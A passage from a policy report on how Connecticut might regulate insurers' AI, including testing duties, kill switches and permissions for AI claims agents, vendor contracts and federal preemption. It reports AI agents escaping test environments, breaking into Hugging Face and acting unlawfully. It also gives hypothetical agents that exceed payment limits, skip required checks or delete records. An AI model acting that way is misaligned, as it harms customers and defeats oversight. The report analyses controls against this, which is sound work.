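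Neither text would clearly have covered PxDx, because Cigna could have argued that its system uses neither AI nor an algorithm and that doctors signed the denials. A third proposal, S.B. 817 from Senate leader Martin Looney, avoided both problems. It would have barred insurers from using any "software tool" to automatically deny or reduce a claim "without detailed review by a clinical peer" (Connecticut General Assembly, *An Act Prohibiting Health Insurers From Using Software Tools to Automatically Downcode*, 2025). The Department could borrow that wording if it wants its testing rules to also cover older systems.

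### The rules for state employees' health plans

Connecticut's September 2026 AI rules apply to the State Employee Health Plan and the Partnership Plan, which covers municipal workers. Unlike the Department's proposal, these rules are based on the state's role as the plans' sponsor. An employer that pays for health coverage can set conditions for the company that processes the claims.

That company is Anthem, which continues to administer medical claims and resumes reviewing medical need under a contract award announced in February, according to the Connecticut Office of the State Comptroller's *Comptroller Sean Scanlon, Anthem, and Quantum Health Announce Continued Partnership* (2026). Anthem could therefore have to follow the state's rules for public employees and the Department's rules for the policies it sells to everyone else.

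Comptroller Sean Scanlon wants legislators to enact similar rules for all state-regulated health plans, Golvala reported. If they did, health insurers would face both an AI statute and any testing duty the Department adopts, while home and auto insurers would face only the testing duty. Because of ERISA, neither the statute nor the testing duty would help workers much if their employers fund their own health plans.

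## Stopping an AI system that acts without authority

The tests described so far measure how often an AI system's decisions are wrong, so they can miss an AI agent that makes the right decision without permission. The second demand Rodriguez reported, for halt mechanisms, addresses that problem.

### Unauthorized actions and wrong decisions

Software can often detect an unauthorized action instantly by comparing what the agent did with what the insurer had permitted, whereas finding a wrong decision requires someone to judge the claim on its merits.

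Suppose a home insurer lets an AI agent pay claims of up to $2,000, and the agent pays $2,600 for a burst pipe. The payment is unauthorized even if the insurer owed the customer that amount. An expert who decided the same claim in a blind test would agree with the agent, so the test would count the payment as a success.

The insurer also requires an adjuster to review every denial. The agent sends a denial letter at 10:02, and the adjuster reads the file and approves the denial at 3:15. The agent still acted without authority, because the customer received the letter before anyone had checked it. An adjuster who knows the letter has gone out also has a reason to agree with it. An examiner who sees both the letter and the approval in the file might miss the problem without comparing the times.

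Using barred data is a less obvious way for an agent to act without authority. Say the insurer prohibits the use of customers' social media in claims, but the agent looks up a claimant's holiday photographs. The search is unauthorized even if the decision is sound and nobody loses money. The account's technical ability to open the site should not count as permission, because if it did, every mistake in setting up an account would widen the agent's authority. This is also more awkward to remedy than an excess payment, because someone has to decide the claim again without the photographs.

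Finally, the agent pays $1,400 on a roofer's invoice that turns out to be forged. It stayed below its limit and completed every check the insurer required, so the payment was a mistake within its authority. Better fraud testing should catch such errors. The payment would be unauthorized, however, if the insurer had told the agent to confirm any invoice above $1,000 with the contractor and the agent had skipped that step.

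As the forged invoice shows, whether an agent has exceeded its authority depends heavily on what the insurer has written down. An agent told only to "settle claims efficiently" could hardly exceed its authority, so an insurer could avoid unauthorized actions on paper by permitting nearly everything. The Department could prevent this by requiring written limits for each agent and by treating any action that breaks insurance law as unauthorized, whatever the insurer permitted.

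### How insurers use agents in 2026

Insurers seem far more interested in AI agents than experienced with them. Beinsure's *Sapiens Insurance AI Maturity Index* (2026) reports that 87% of survey respondents prioritized agentic AI, but only 16% had adopted it. Two-thirds expected autonomous AI within three years. Sapiens sells software to insurers, so it would benefit from a large gap between interest and adoption. Still, the adoption figure is useful for checking marketing claims.

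Vendors are marketing AI agents for insurance work. In September, CLARA Analytics launched what it calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims, according to Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026). The chief executive of Cytora, another vendor, claimed that its work with Zurich proves agents have moved beyond experiments (O'Hanlon, *Cytora CEO says Zurich proves agentic AI is beyond pilots*, 2026). Neither statement establishes how much an agent may do without a person's approval, which matters most for a rule on halting. An agent that only drafts letters for an adjuster to send needs much less control than one that can send them itself.

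Some AI agents will deal directly with customers. Allstate's chief executive, Tom Wilson, has announced plans for one that would serve as a personal assistant (Hemenway, 2026, *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers*).

Customers are also starting to use their own AI agents to collect quotes and compare premiums. PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026) describes how insurers are opening their sales channels to these agents under certain conditions. An insurer can refuse to deal with a customer's agent but cannot switch it off. The customer also sets the limits of the agent's authority, so if the agent buys a policy with a $10,000 deductible when the customer wanted $1,000, the insurer may have no way of knowing. A Connecticut rule on insurers' own systems would probably not cover that mistake.

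### From narrow permissions to a manual fallback

Several ordinary controls can prevent unauthorized actions or stop them early. The Connecticut Insurance Department may ask for different ones, but an insurer could reasonably start with these and describe them in the AIS Program the Department already expects.

The insurer first gives the agent its own account, with access only to what its job requires. An agent that handles roof claims needs to read the policy and the claim and to request a payment, but not to search social media or change a customer's bank details. If the account cannot open a site, the insurer does not have to rely on the agent to follow a rule against using it. A separate account also lets staff cut off the agent without locking out the adjusters.

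The insurer should build payment limits into the payment system, because an agent can fail to follow a limit that exists only in its instructions. With only a cap on each payment, the agent could still pay $1,300 twice for the same pipe, so the insurer also needs a limit for each claim. It also needs a limit on total payments per hour to stop a rapid series of small payments.

The insurer can require a person's approval before some actions. The mail system could hold every denial letter until an adjuster releases it, which would have prevented the letter at 10:02. Approval takes staff time, so it makes most sense for actions that are hard to reverse or that seriously affect a customer.

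The insurer needs a record of each action, including the time, the data the agent opened, the amount and the name of anyone who approved it. The agent must not be able to change this record. Without the record, an insurer could stop a faulty agent but would not know which customers had received a wrong letter.

Software can compare the record with the agent's permissions and suspend the agent automatically. The insurer might set it to do so after the agent tries once to open data that is off limits to it, or after the payment system rejects three of the agent's payments within ten minutes. The insurer loses no money when a payment is rejected, but several rejections in a row suggest that something has gone wrong with the agent.

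Automatic rules only cover faults that someone anticipated, so a named person must also be able to stop the agent at any hour, with a deputy for nights and holidays. This person should not need permission from the manager whose targets depend on the agent. Besides disabling the agent's account, someone has to cancel or hold any actions it has already scheduled, such as 400 payments due that evening. An insurer should practice and time this procedure, since one that is expected to take five minutes may take two hours if the only person with the right password can't be reached.

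The last control is a manual fallback. Staff need written procedures, access to the files and enough recent practice to handle urgent claims themselves. An insurer that has dismissed most of its adjusters may be reluctant to stop an agent even when it should.

### The price of a slow stop

Suppose a health insurer's agent makes 600 payments an hour, day and night. After a software update, 3% of the payments exceed its authority, and the insurer loses $1,800 on each of those. The limit exists only in the agent's instructions, so the payment system does not refuse them. The loss is

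600 × 0.03 × $1,800 = $32,400 per hour

| Time until the agent stops | Payments made | Payments beyond authority | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 100 | 3 | $5,400 |
| 1 hour | 600 | 18 | $32,400 |
| 8 hours | 4,800 | 144 | $259,200 |
| 24 hours | 14,400 | 432 | $777,600 |

If an AI system acting without authority does harm at a constant rate, stopping it after a day allows 144 times as much harm as stopping it after ten minutes. Most of that delay would probably pass before anyone noticed the problem, since disabling an account takes moments once someone decides to do it.

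If staff checked a random 1% of payments, or six an hour, they would have to check about 33 on average to find one beyond the agent's authority. That would take five and a half hours, by which time the insurer would have lost about $180,000. Software that compares every payment with the limit would also have to check about 33 on average, but the agent makes that many payments in just over three minutes.

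If software can recognize an excess payment, the payment system could refuse it and the insurer would lose nothing. Firm limits are therefore better than a halt mechanism wherever an insurer can state the limit precisely. The halt mechanism matters for problems that no one wrote a rule for, such as an agent that starts sending customers letters about other people's claims. A person has to notice these problems, so stopping the agent is likely to take hours rather than minutes.

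The table also leaves out harm to customers. An insurer can absorb a loss of $32,400, but if the agent had sent 18 unreviewed denials an hour instead of 18 excess payments, the insurer might have saved money while patients went without treatment. An insurer that watches only for unusual spending would not notice those denials. Insurers should also set alarms for sudden changes in the number of denials, cancellations and delayed claims.

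### The cost of halting

Stopping the health insurer's agent also stops the 582 payments an hour it has authority to make. Most of the people and clinics waiting for that money have done nothing wrong, and the insurer still has legal duties to them.

Connecticut's Unfair Insurance Practices Act generally gives health insurers 20 days to pay a complete claim filed electronically and 60 days to pay one filed on paper. After that, the insurer owes interest at 15% a year. For other kinds of insurance, the act treats it as unfair for an insurer to make a general practice of failing to act reasonably promptly on claims. An insurer could not count on a software failure to excuse late payment.

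These deadlines allow a short halt. Suppose the insurer stops the agent for three days while ten employees work eight hours a day and process 12 claims an hour each. They handle 960 claims a day while 14,400 arrive, so the backlog reaches 40,320. If the repaired agent can process 900 claims an hour, the backlog shrinks by 300 an hour and is cleared in less than six days. If the insurer handles the oldest claims first, nobody waits more than about three days longer than usual. The insurer would still meet the 20-day limit unless it was already close to it.

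Three days is too long for some people, such as a patient who needs approval for urgent surgery or a family who need a hotel tonight because their house has burned down. The fallback staff should handle such cases first. Halting an underwriting agent can also do harm. If a buyer can't get home insurance before the day of the purchase, for example, the mortgage lender may refuse to release the money.

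False alarms make automatic suspension less attractive, but perhaps not by much. Suppose an hour's pause costs the insurer $2,000 in overtime whether or not the alarm is real, and prevents a $32,400 loss if it is real. The pause is worth its cost if the chance of a real fault is at least 2,000 / 32,400, or about 6%. The insurer could pause the agent at every alarm and come out slightly ahead even if 15 alarms in 16 were false. This calculation ignores the inconvenience to customers, which is a reason to keep pauses short and investigate quickly.

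A partial halt can be less disruptive. The insurer could suspend payments above $1,000 and let the agent continue with smaller ones, if the payment system can separate them. But staff can't tell which actions are still safe until they understand the fault, and in the first hour they usually don't. A more cautious approach would be to stop everything and then restore the agent's permissions in stages, starting with the easiest claims. Someone outside the business unit that relies on the agent should approve the restart, after the insurer has found the cause and repeated its tests.

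### The attorneys general's letter

Concern about AI agents that exceed their authority extends beyond insurance. Twenty-six attorneys general, including Connecticut's William Tong, called for immediate federal regulation of AI in a letter to congressional leaders dated 23 September 2026. They represent 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa.

The letter centers on an incident in July. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had left a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged that their agents had also reached the open internet and taken dangerous and unlawful actions. The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI knew what its agents could do but did not monitor them adequately, according to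 Connecticut Daily Intel's *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

These incidents are weak evidence of how often a claims agent would exceed a payment limit, because they involved AI developers testing advanced models, whereas an insurer can confine its agent to a narrow job with few permissions. But they show that even an expert company can fail to notice what its agents are doing. In August, 15 Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that Hugging Face had noticed the break-in and gone to the FBI while OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were behind it, Connecticut Daily Intel reports. Insurers should also expect some warnings to come from outside. A bank or a roofing contractor may be the first to see a strange payment, and if customer service takes two days to pass on the message, a fast halt mechanism loses much of its benefit.

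The attorneys general blame the behavior partly on reinforcement learning, a training method in which developers reward a model for reaching its goal. They argue that such rewards lead models to take reckless measures to finish a task. An insurer could create a similar problem on a smaller scale if it trained an agent to close as many claims as possible, with no penalty for exceeding its authority. The agent could learn to skip the checks that slow it down.

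The attorneys general asked Congress for expert-led federal oversight of safety testing, government-led investigations of incidents with public findings, and safety leaders free from profit pressures. They also want international cooperation on the pace of AI development. Finally, they asked that any federal law leave state AI laws in place and let state officials enforce the federal protections. This last demand matters most to Connecticut's insurance regulator, because a federal law that overrode state AI rules could displace a Connecticut halt requirement, depending on its wording.

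Tong called for "coherent, cohesive leadership from Washington," but the Trump administration has so far rejected calls for federal AI regulation. Tong does not run the Department, so his signature on the letter is not evidence that it prompted the December proposal. But his office would review whether the proposal is legal if it is a regulation.

### New York's inquiry and the banks

Federal banking agencies placed agentic AI outside their guidance in 2026, a contrast that Pape drew in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). By October, however, regulators in the United States and Europe were examining banks' use of agents and banks' ability to recover from serious disruptions, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *Banks Are Embracing AI*. This ability to recover is the banking counterpart of an insurer's manual fallback.

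New York has started by asking questions. In the week of 30 November 2026, its Department of Financial Services issued a request for information on agents that deal with consumers, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026). The regulator, which supervises both banks and insurers, asked firms to describe the benefits and risks of agents and the safeguards that institutions could use. The questions fall into four areas:

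- use cases, benefits and risks
- data use and training
- agents' actions and controls
- cybersecurity risks

The questions about actions and controls are closest to Connecticut's proposal. New York's regulator already knows that companies use agents to automate insurance functions, give personalized financial advice and provide customer service. According to PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026), it also wants to know who pays for AI assistants' recommendations. An assistant that steers customers toward the insurer paying the highest commission may be acting as its operator intended, so a mechanism for halting unauthorized actions would not help those customers.

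In June, acting superintendent Kaitlin Asrow had told a conference at the New York Federal Reserve that her agency was watching agents closely. She was working out how its long-standing consumer protections should apply to them, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York's Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*. She has said the answers to the new request will inform future policy, but the request does not require insurers to install any control. Connecticut is already proposing a requirement. If it finishes first, it will have less evidence about how agents behave in practice, but insurers that build a halt mechanism for Connecticut could show New York how well it works. The research center FinRegLab had argued a year earlier, in *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025), that agents pose challenges for financial services beyond those they share with other AI. That supports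 giving agents separate rules instead of extending the rules for predictive models.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, is also setting up an office to monitor safety compliance by very large AI companies. She said it could explore a "kill switch," according to Justin (2026), in *Hochul Says New York's New AI Compliance Office Could Explore 'Kill Switch'*. Under Connecticut's proposal, by contrast, an insurer would stop its own system. But if a state or a developer shut down a widely used model, every insurer with agents built on it would lose them at the same time and need its manual fallback, even if its own agents had never exceeded their authority.

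## Who answers for vendors' AI, and how the rules are enforced

Few insurers build all their own AI. A home insurer might buy roof ratings from one company and rent an AI claims agent from another, and both products might run on a third company's model. If either product leads to an unlawful denial, the Department will hold the insurer responsible.

### Why buying a model does not shift the blame

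In Bulletin MC-25, the Connecticut Insurance Department expects insurers to check that decisions made with a vendor's system will meet "the legal standards imposed on the Insurer itself." It puts this duty on insurers because they have the contract with the customer and hold a license, which gives the Department power over them that it usually lacks over a software company. If responsibility moved to whoever built the model, an insurer could avoid the rules on unfair discrimination by outsourcing the decisions most likely to break them.

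A contract can require the vendor to reimburse the insurer, but often only in part. If a faulty model causes an insurer to underpay claims by $400,000, the insurer owes its customers the full amount. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees of $50,000, the insurer can recover only that much from the vendor.

### What to put in the contract

Some vendors' products return only "accept" or "refer." To test the model by comparing predicted with actual losses, an insurer also needs the predicted risk for each applicant and the version of the model that produced it.

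The insurer also needs notice of updates, early enough to try the new version on old cases. The notice should cover changes such as more time, new tools or wider permissions as well as new versions of the model, since a vendor could use these to change what a claims agent can do without changing the version number. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, gave state regulators a related example in August, recorded in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). When the UK AI Security Institute gave advanced models ten times as much computing budget on simulated cyberattacks, their performance improved by 59% without any retraining.

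Bulletin MC-25 suggests two contract terms, "where appropriate and available." One lets the insurer audit the vendor or receive reports from qualified auditors. The other requires the vendor to cooperate promptly when a regulator asks about its product. Without the second term, an examiner could ask the insurer a question that only the vendor can answer, and the vendor might refuse because the answer is a trade secret.

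The bulletin contains no suggested contract term for halting an agent. If an agent runs on the vendor's servers, the insurer needs its own way to cut off the agent's access and a contractual right to use it. If the insurer instead had to ask the vendor, and the vendor promised a reply within four business hours, a fault that began at 6 p.m. on Friday could continue until 1 p.m. on Monday. At the $32,400 an hour in excess payments from the earlier example, those 67 hours would cost about $2.2 million.

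Insurers can't always get these terms. Imsirovic said testing rights and notice of important updates can be much harder to get than controls an insurer sets up itself.

### A small insurer and a secretive vendor

A small home insurer with 300 high-risk policies might buy its risk scores from a vendor with hundreds of clients. If the vendor refuses to reveal its formula, variables or training data, the insurer is too small a customer to insist.

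An insurer can still test a vendor's model without seeing its formula. It could submit old applications and compare the scores with the claims that followed, or change one fact at a time, such as the postcode, to see how the score changes. It could also score the same 200 applications every week. If the model is deterministic, any change in those scores would show that the vendor had updated it without notice. The insurer should make sure that its contract doesn't forbid such tests.

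These tests would not reveal whether the vendor used social media or other data that the insurer has barred. The insurer also has too few claims to detect a fault reliably. As calculated earlier, 30 claims on 300 policies, against a predicted 24, could easily be due to chance. Ten similar clients with the same result would together have 300 claims against a predicted 240, which would be strong evidence of a fault. The vendor could pool its clients' results and pay an independent actuary to report on them, without showing any client the formula.

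If the vendor refuses that too, the insurer could use the score only to approve applicants and have an underwriter assess everyone else without seeing it. Nobody would then be denied coverage because of a secret score, although some people would wait longer. These assessments take staff time, and an insurer that can't spare it should probably look for another vendor.

The Department would encourage vendors to keep information secret if it accepted their refusal to share it as an excuse. But a strict rule could push small insurers toward the few large vendors that can afford to comply. Imsirovic warned that when many insurers rely on the same provider, a single weakness can affect all of them at once.

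### The NAIC's work on vendors

The NAIC has a separate working group on data and models from outside suppliers. It met on 23 March 2026 to discuss revising its proposed framework for regulating those suppliers, according to Silverstein (2026), in *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group*.

The NAIC has also proposed a registry of vendors. According to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy, the registry would not be a licensing system or relieve insurers of their duty to check their vendors. It could still save work if regulators used it to question each vendor once, instead of through each of its clients. Its effect on small insurers would depend largely on what vendors had to disclose and whether insurers could use unregistered vendors.

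California's insurance department has scheduled a public workshop for 15 December on subjects that include insurers' responsibility for vendors' technology, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). It is also surveying insurers about their use of AI and the role of vendors, with answers due on 30 December.

### How an examination proceeds

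Sections 38a-15 and 38a-16 of the Connecticut General Statutes authorize the Department to carry out market conduct examinations and investigations. It can start them as part of routine monitoring or after consumers complain. Routine monitoring matters more for AI, because people rarely know when a model has caused them to be treated wrongly.

According to Bulletin MC-25, the Department may ask for a list of the insurer's models, the thresholds it uses, its tests for drift, and the outcomes of its decisions. For a vendor's system, it may also request the contract, the insurer's checks before buying, and any audits. The Department expects answers "regardless of the existence or scope" of an AIS Program, so an insurer without one faces the same inquiry. The Department can hire outside specialists, which would help if its own examiners can't rerun a complex model.

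Examiners typically begin by requesting an insurer's records from a set period. They review a sample of files, question staff, and send the insurer a draft report that it can dispute. Many cases end with an agreed order, in which the insurer promises to correct the problems and pays a fine.

Sampling is better at finding scattered human mistakes than a fault in software. Under the NAIC's handbook, examiners customarily tolerate errors in up to 7% of sampled claim files. If an insurer's software wrongly denied every claim for a certain blood test, and those claims made up 2% of the total, a sample of 100 files would contain about two of them and the insurer would probably pass. Examiners could catch the fault by asking for denial rates by type of treatment.

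### Charges and penalties

The main statute is the Connecticut Unfair Insurance Practices Act, and separate rating laws cover prices.

For most claims-handling offenses, the Department has to show that the insurer committed them often enough to indicate a general business practice. That is easier to show when software made the same error in 5,000 cases than when an adjuster made it once. Customers can also sue over these offenses under the state's general consumer protection law, as the Connecticut Supreme Court held in *Mead v. Burns* (1986), but they too have to show a general business practice.

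Before penalizing an insurer under the act, the commissioner must bring charges and hold a hearing. The commissioner can then fine the insurer up to $5,000 per violation, with a maximum of $50,000, and order it to stop the violations. If the insurer knew or reasonably should have known that it was violating the act, the limits rise to $25,000 per violation and $250,000 in any six-month period, and the commissioner can suspend or revoke its license.

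In both cases, ten violations are enough to reach the maximum fine. If each wrongful denial counted as a violation, an agent that sent 18 an hour would reach the maximum in 33 minutes, and further denials would not increase the fine. A large insurer has more to fear from losing its license, repaying customers and bad publicity.

A testing duty could matter most in deciding what an insurer "should have known." Today, a company that never tested a model after launch might argue that it had no reason to suspect a fault. A requirement to test every quarter would make that argument much weaker. An insurer that tested, found the fault and ignored it would be in the worst position. But the Department should not penalize every bad test result, because that would strengthen insurers' incentive to test less thoroughly.

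### The NAIC's evaluation tool

The NAIC is developing the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, formerly the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a standard set of questions that examiners can ask about AI. Version 5.0, which the working group prepared for public comment in September 2026, has four parts.

| Part | What the insurer provides |
|---|---|
| Exhibit A | The number of AI systems and models in each area, such as underwriting and claims, with an inventory |
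| Exhibit B | Its AIS Program, including how it tests vendors' systems and whether the testers are independent of the developers |
| Exhibit C | Details of each high-risk model, including its vendor, its limitations, how the insurer monitors it and the date of the last test |
| Exhibit D | The data behind its models, in 25 categories such as aerial imagery, income and social media, and where the data came from |

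A regulator can begin with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer uses little AI. The supplement is optional for regulators and adds no requirements to the AIS Program. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, described the supplement as part of learning what companies are doing and "what controls are in place," according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (2025).

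Under a rule on ongoing testing, the date of an insurer's last test would be easy to check, but it says little about the quality of the test. Imsirovic suggested asking what the insurer did when a model drifted, such as changing a threshold or adding human review. He considers a monitoring dashboard weak evidence if it never leads to changes.

Another weakness of Exhibit C is that insurers set their own criteria for "high-risk," so a company could rate its claims model as moderate and avoid the detailed questions. The supplement partly addresses this by asking for a model's risk before any controls are applied, so an insurer can't call a model low-risk merely because a doctor signs its denials.

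The ACLI, which represents life insurers, suggested narrowing the scope to exclude algorithms that do not make autonomous decisions, according to NAIC minutes. Regulators refused because such systems still influence decisions. By that reasoning, it would be hard to exclude a system like Cigna's just because doctors made the final decision.

### The 2026 pilot

Connecticut is one of 12 states trying out the supplement, alongside California, Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. The pilot began in March and was due to run through September, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026), though the working group expected some states to finish later. Some states used the questions in examinations already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. In *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation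 Tool Pilot Request*, the law firm Foley & Lardner advised companies to treat such a request as "a de facto early exam-style inquiry."

The lessons made public by the end of August were mostly about the questions rather than how well insurers' models worked. After feedback from states and companies, the working group clarified terms such as "direct consumer impact," which now covers both systems that advise a human and those that decide alone. It also added a question about how insurers test and monitor vendors' systems.

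In September, Law360 reported that the NAIC was extending the pilot to machine learning. This probably refers to version 5.0's new guidance on machine learning, which singles out generalized linear models. In a common version of these formulas, the insurer multiplies a base rate by a factor for each trait:

expected claim rate = base rate × factor₁ × factor₂ × …

Some formulas multiply a base rate by a factor for each risk. With a base rate of 4%, a factor of 1.5 for an old roof and a factor of 1.2 for a coastal location, the expected rate for a home with both is 4% × 1.5 × 1.2 = 7.2%. An actuary can read every factor, so companies may see little point in reporting these formulas as AI. But the factor of 1.5 can become outdated or stand in for race, just as a newer model's output can. In version 5.0, insurers count these formulas separately from other models, which lets regulators leave them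 out of later questions.

The NAIC planned two rounds of public comment and a possible vote on version 7.0 at its fall meeting, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. Insurance Journal's *Wisconsin Insurance Commissioner Houdek Stepping Down* (2026) reported that Nathan Houdek, the Wisconsin commissioner who chaired the working group in August, left office on 4 December.

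### Examining a halt mechanism

The questions in Version 5.0 cover how an insurer assesses the autonomy and reversibility of its AI, but not how the insurer would stop an agent. Pilot states can add their own questions, so Connecticut could ask for the result of the insurer's last shutdown drill.

Regulators discussed such controls at the August meeting, which Hershman attended. Imsirovic said examiners should look for a kill switch that returns the process to a safe state, in addition to the permissions, logs and human override described earlier. Vermont's Mary Block compared planning for a shutdown to planning for the loss of a key employee. Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada raised the harder case of an agent that irreversibly deletes the company's claims records to free up storage. A kill switch would come too late for that, so the insurer would also need backups the agent can't reach.

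Hershman asked how regulators should match governance to the type of AI and its risks. Imsirovic replied that the stakes matter more than the label, so an agent that makes narrow policy changes may need less control than one that pays claims. He said that insurers' agents were mostly in early pilots. Companies usually assured him in conversation that a human was in the loop, but he had not seen much documentation, which an examiner would need.

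### Cost and uniformity

Insurers worry about having to satisfy different AI rules in each state. David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association said the industry agreed there was no need for a model law and preferred further NAIC guidance, according to NAIC (2025) minutes. Hilton (2025) also reported industry resistance to the NAIC's AI evaluation tool in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*.

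The NAIC can't impose uniformity, and states can change the supplement's questions, so an insurer could receive 12 versions of it. Version 5.0 reduces duplication by letting a company refer to answers it has already given another state, which the regulator may accept if they are still current. Differences in frequency are also manageable, because if Connecticut wanted quarterly tests and another state annual ones, the quarterly tests could satisfy both. Insurers would have more trouble if states prescribed different testing methods, as Colorado and New York have started to do for discrimination.

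Small insurers have a stronger complaint, because testing could take a larger share of their revenue. If a basic testing program costs $150,000 a year whatever the company's size, that is 0.75% of revenue for an insurer that collects $20 million in premiums, but less than 0.01% for one that collects $2 billion.

Bulletin MC-25 already lets insurers fit their controls to their use of AI, and a small company may have only one or two models. Insurers that use the same vendor's model could also share the cost of testing it. If 50 of them split a $100,000 test, each would pay $2,000. Each would still need some checks of its own, because a model that works nationally could fail on houses along the Connecticut coast.

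Exempting small insurers entirely would be hard to justify, since a wrongful denial does the same harm whatever the insurer's size. But the Department could let them run outcome tests less often, because with only 300 policies in a risk band, monthly results would mostly reflect chance.

### Could federal law override Connecticut's rules?

A single federal standard would remove the differences between states, and the Trump administration has pushed for one. In December 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14365, which began what Respan's *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool* (2026) calls a "federal-state preemption fight," a dispute over whether federal law should override state law. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for proposed legislation to override them.

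An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. A House draft followed in June 2026, but *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that month that Congress had stalled and that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. In late October, New York was enacting further restrictions on companion chatbots, according to *New York State Bans 'Unsafe' Chatbots for Kids* (Levy, 2026).

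Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a federal statute does not override a state law enacted to regulate the business of insurance unless the federal statute "specifically relates to the business of insurance." If Congress barred states from regulating AI models without mentioning insurance, Connecticut could argue that its testing rule survives because it governs how insurers choose customers and pay claims. The state's new rules on automated hiring would not have this protection, even when the employer is an insurer, because hiring staff is not the business of insurance.

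The protection disappears if Congress explicitly includes insurance in the ban. The protection may also depend on the proposal's legal form, since the act protects laws that a state has "enacted," which describes a statute or a regulation better than a bulletin. If a court set aside a bulletin, the Department could still enforce the insurance laws on which it was based.

The act would also help Connecticut defend itself against the Justice Department's task force. One argument suggested in the order is that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court has long read McCarran-Ferguson as removing most such limits on state insurance rules. The act would not block a claim that a rule violates free speech. The order criticized Colorado's broader law on algorithmic discrimination, suggesting it might force models to produce false results. Testing for racial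 disparities is therefore a more likely target than a halt mechanism.

Rules that bind vendors directly would be more open to legal challenge than rules that bind insurers, because selling software to insurers is not clearly the business of insurance. Connecticut would reduce that risk by placing the duties on insurers and leaving them to get what they need from vendors by contract.
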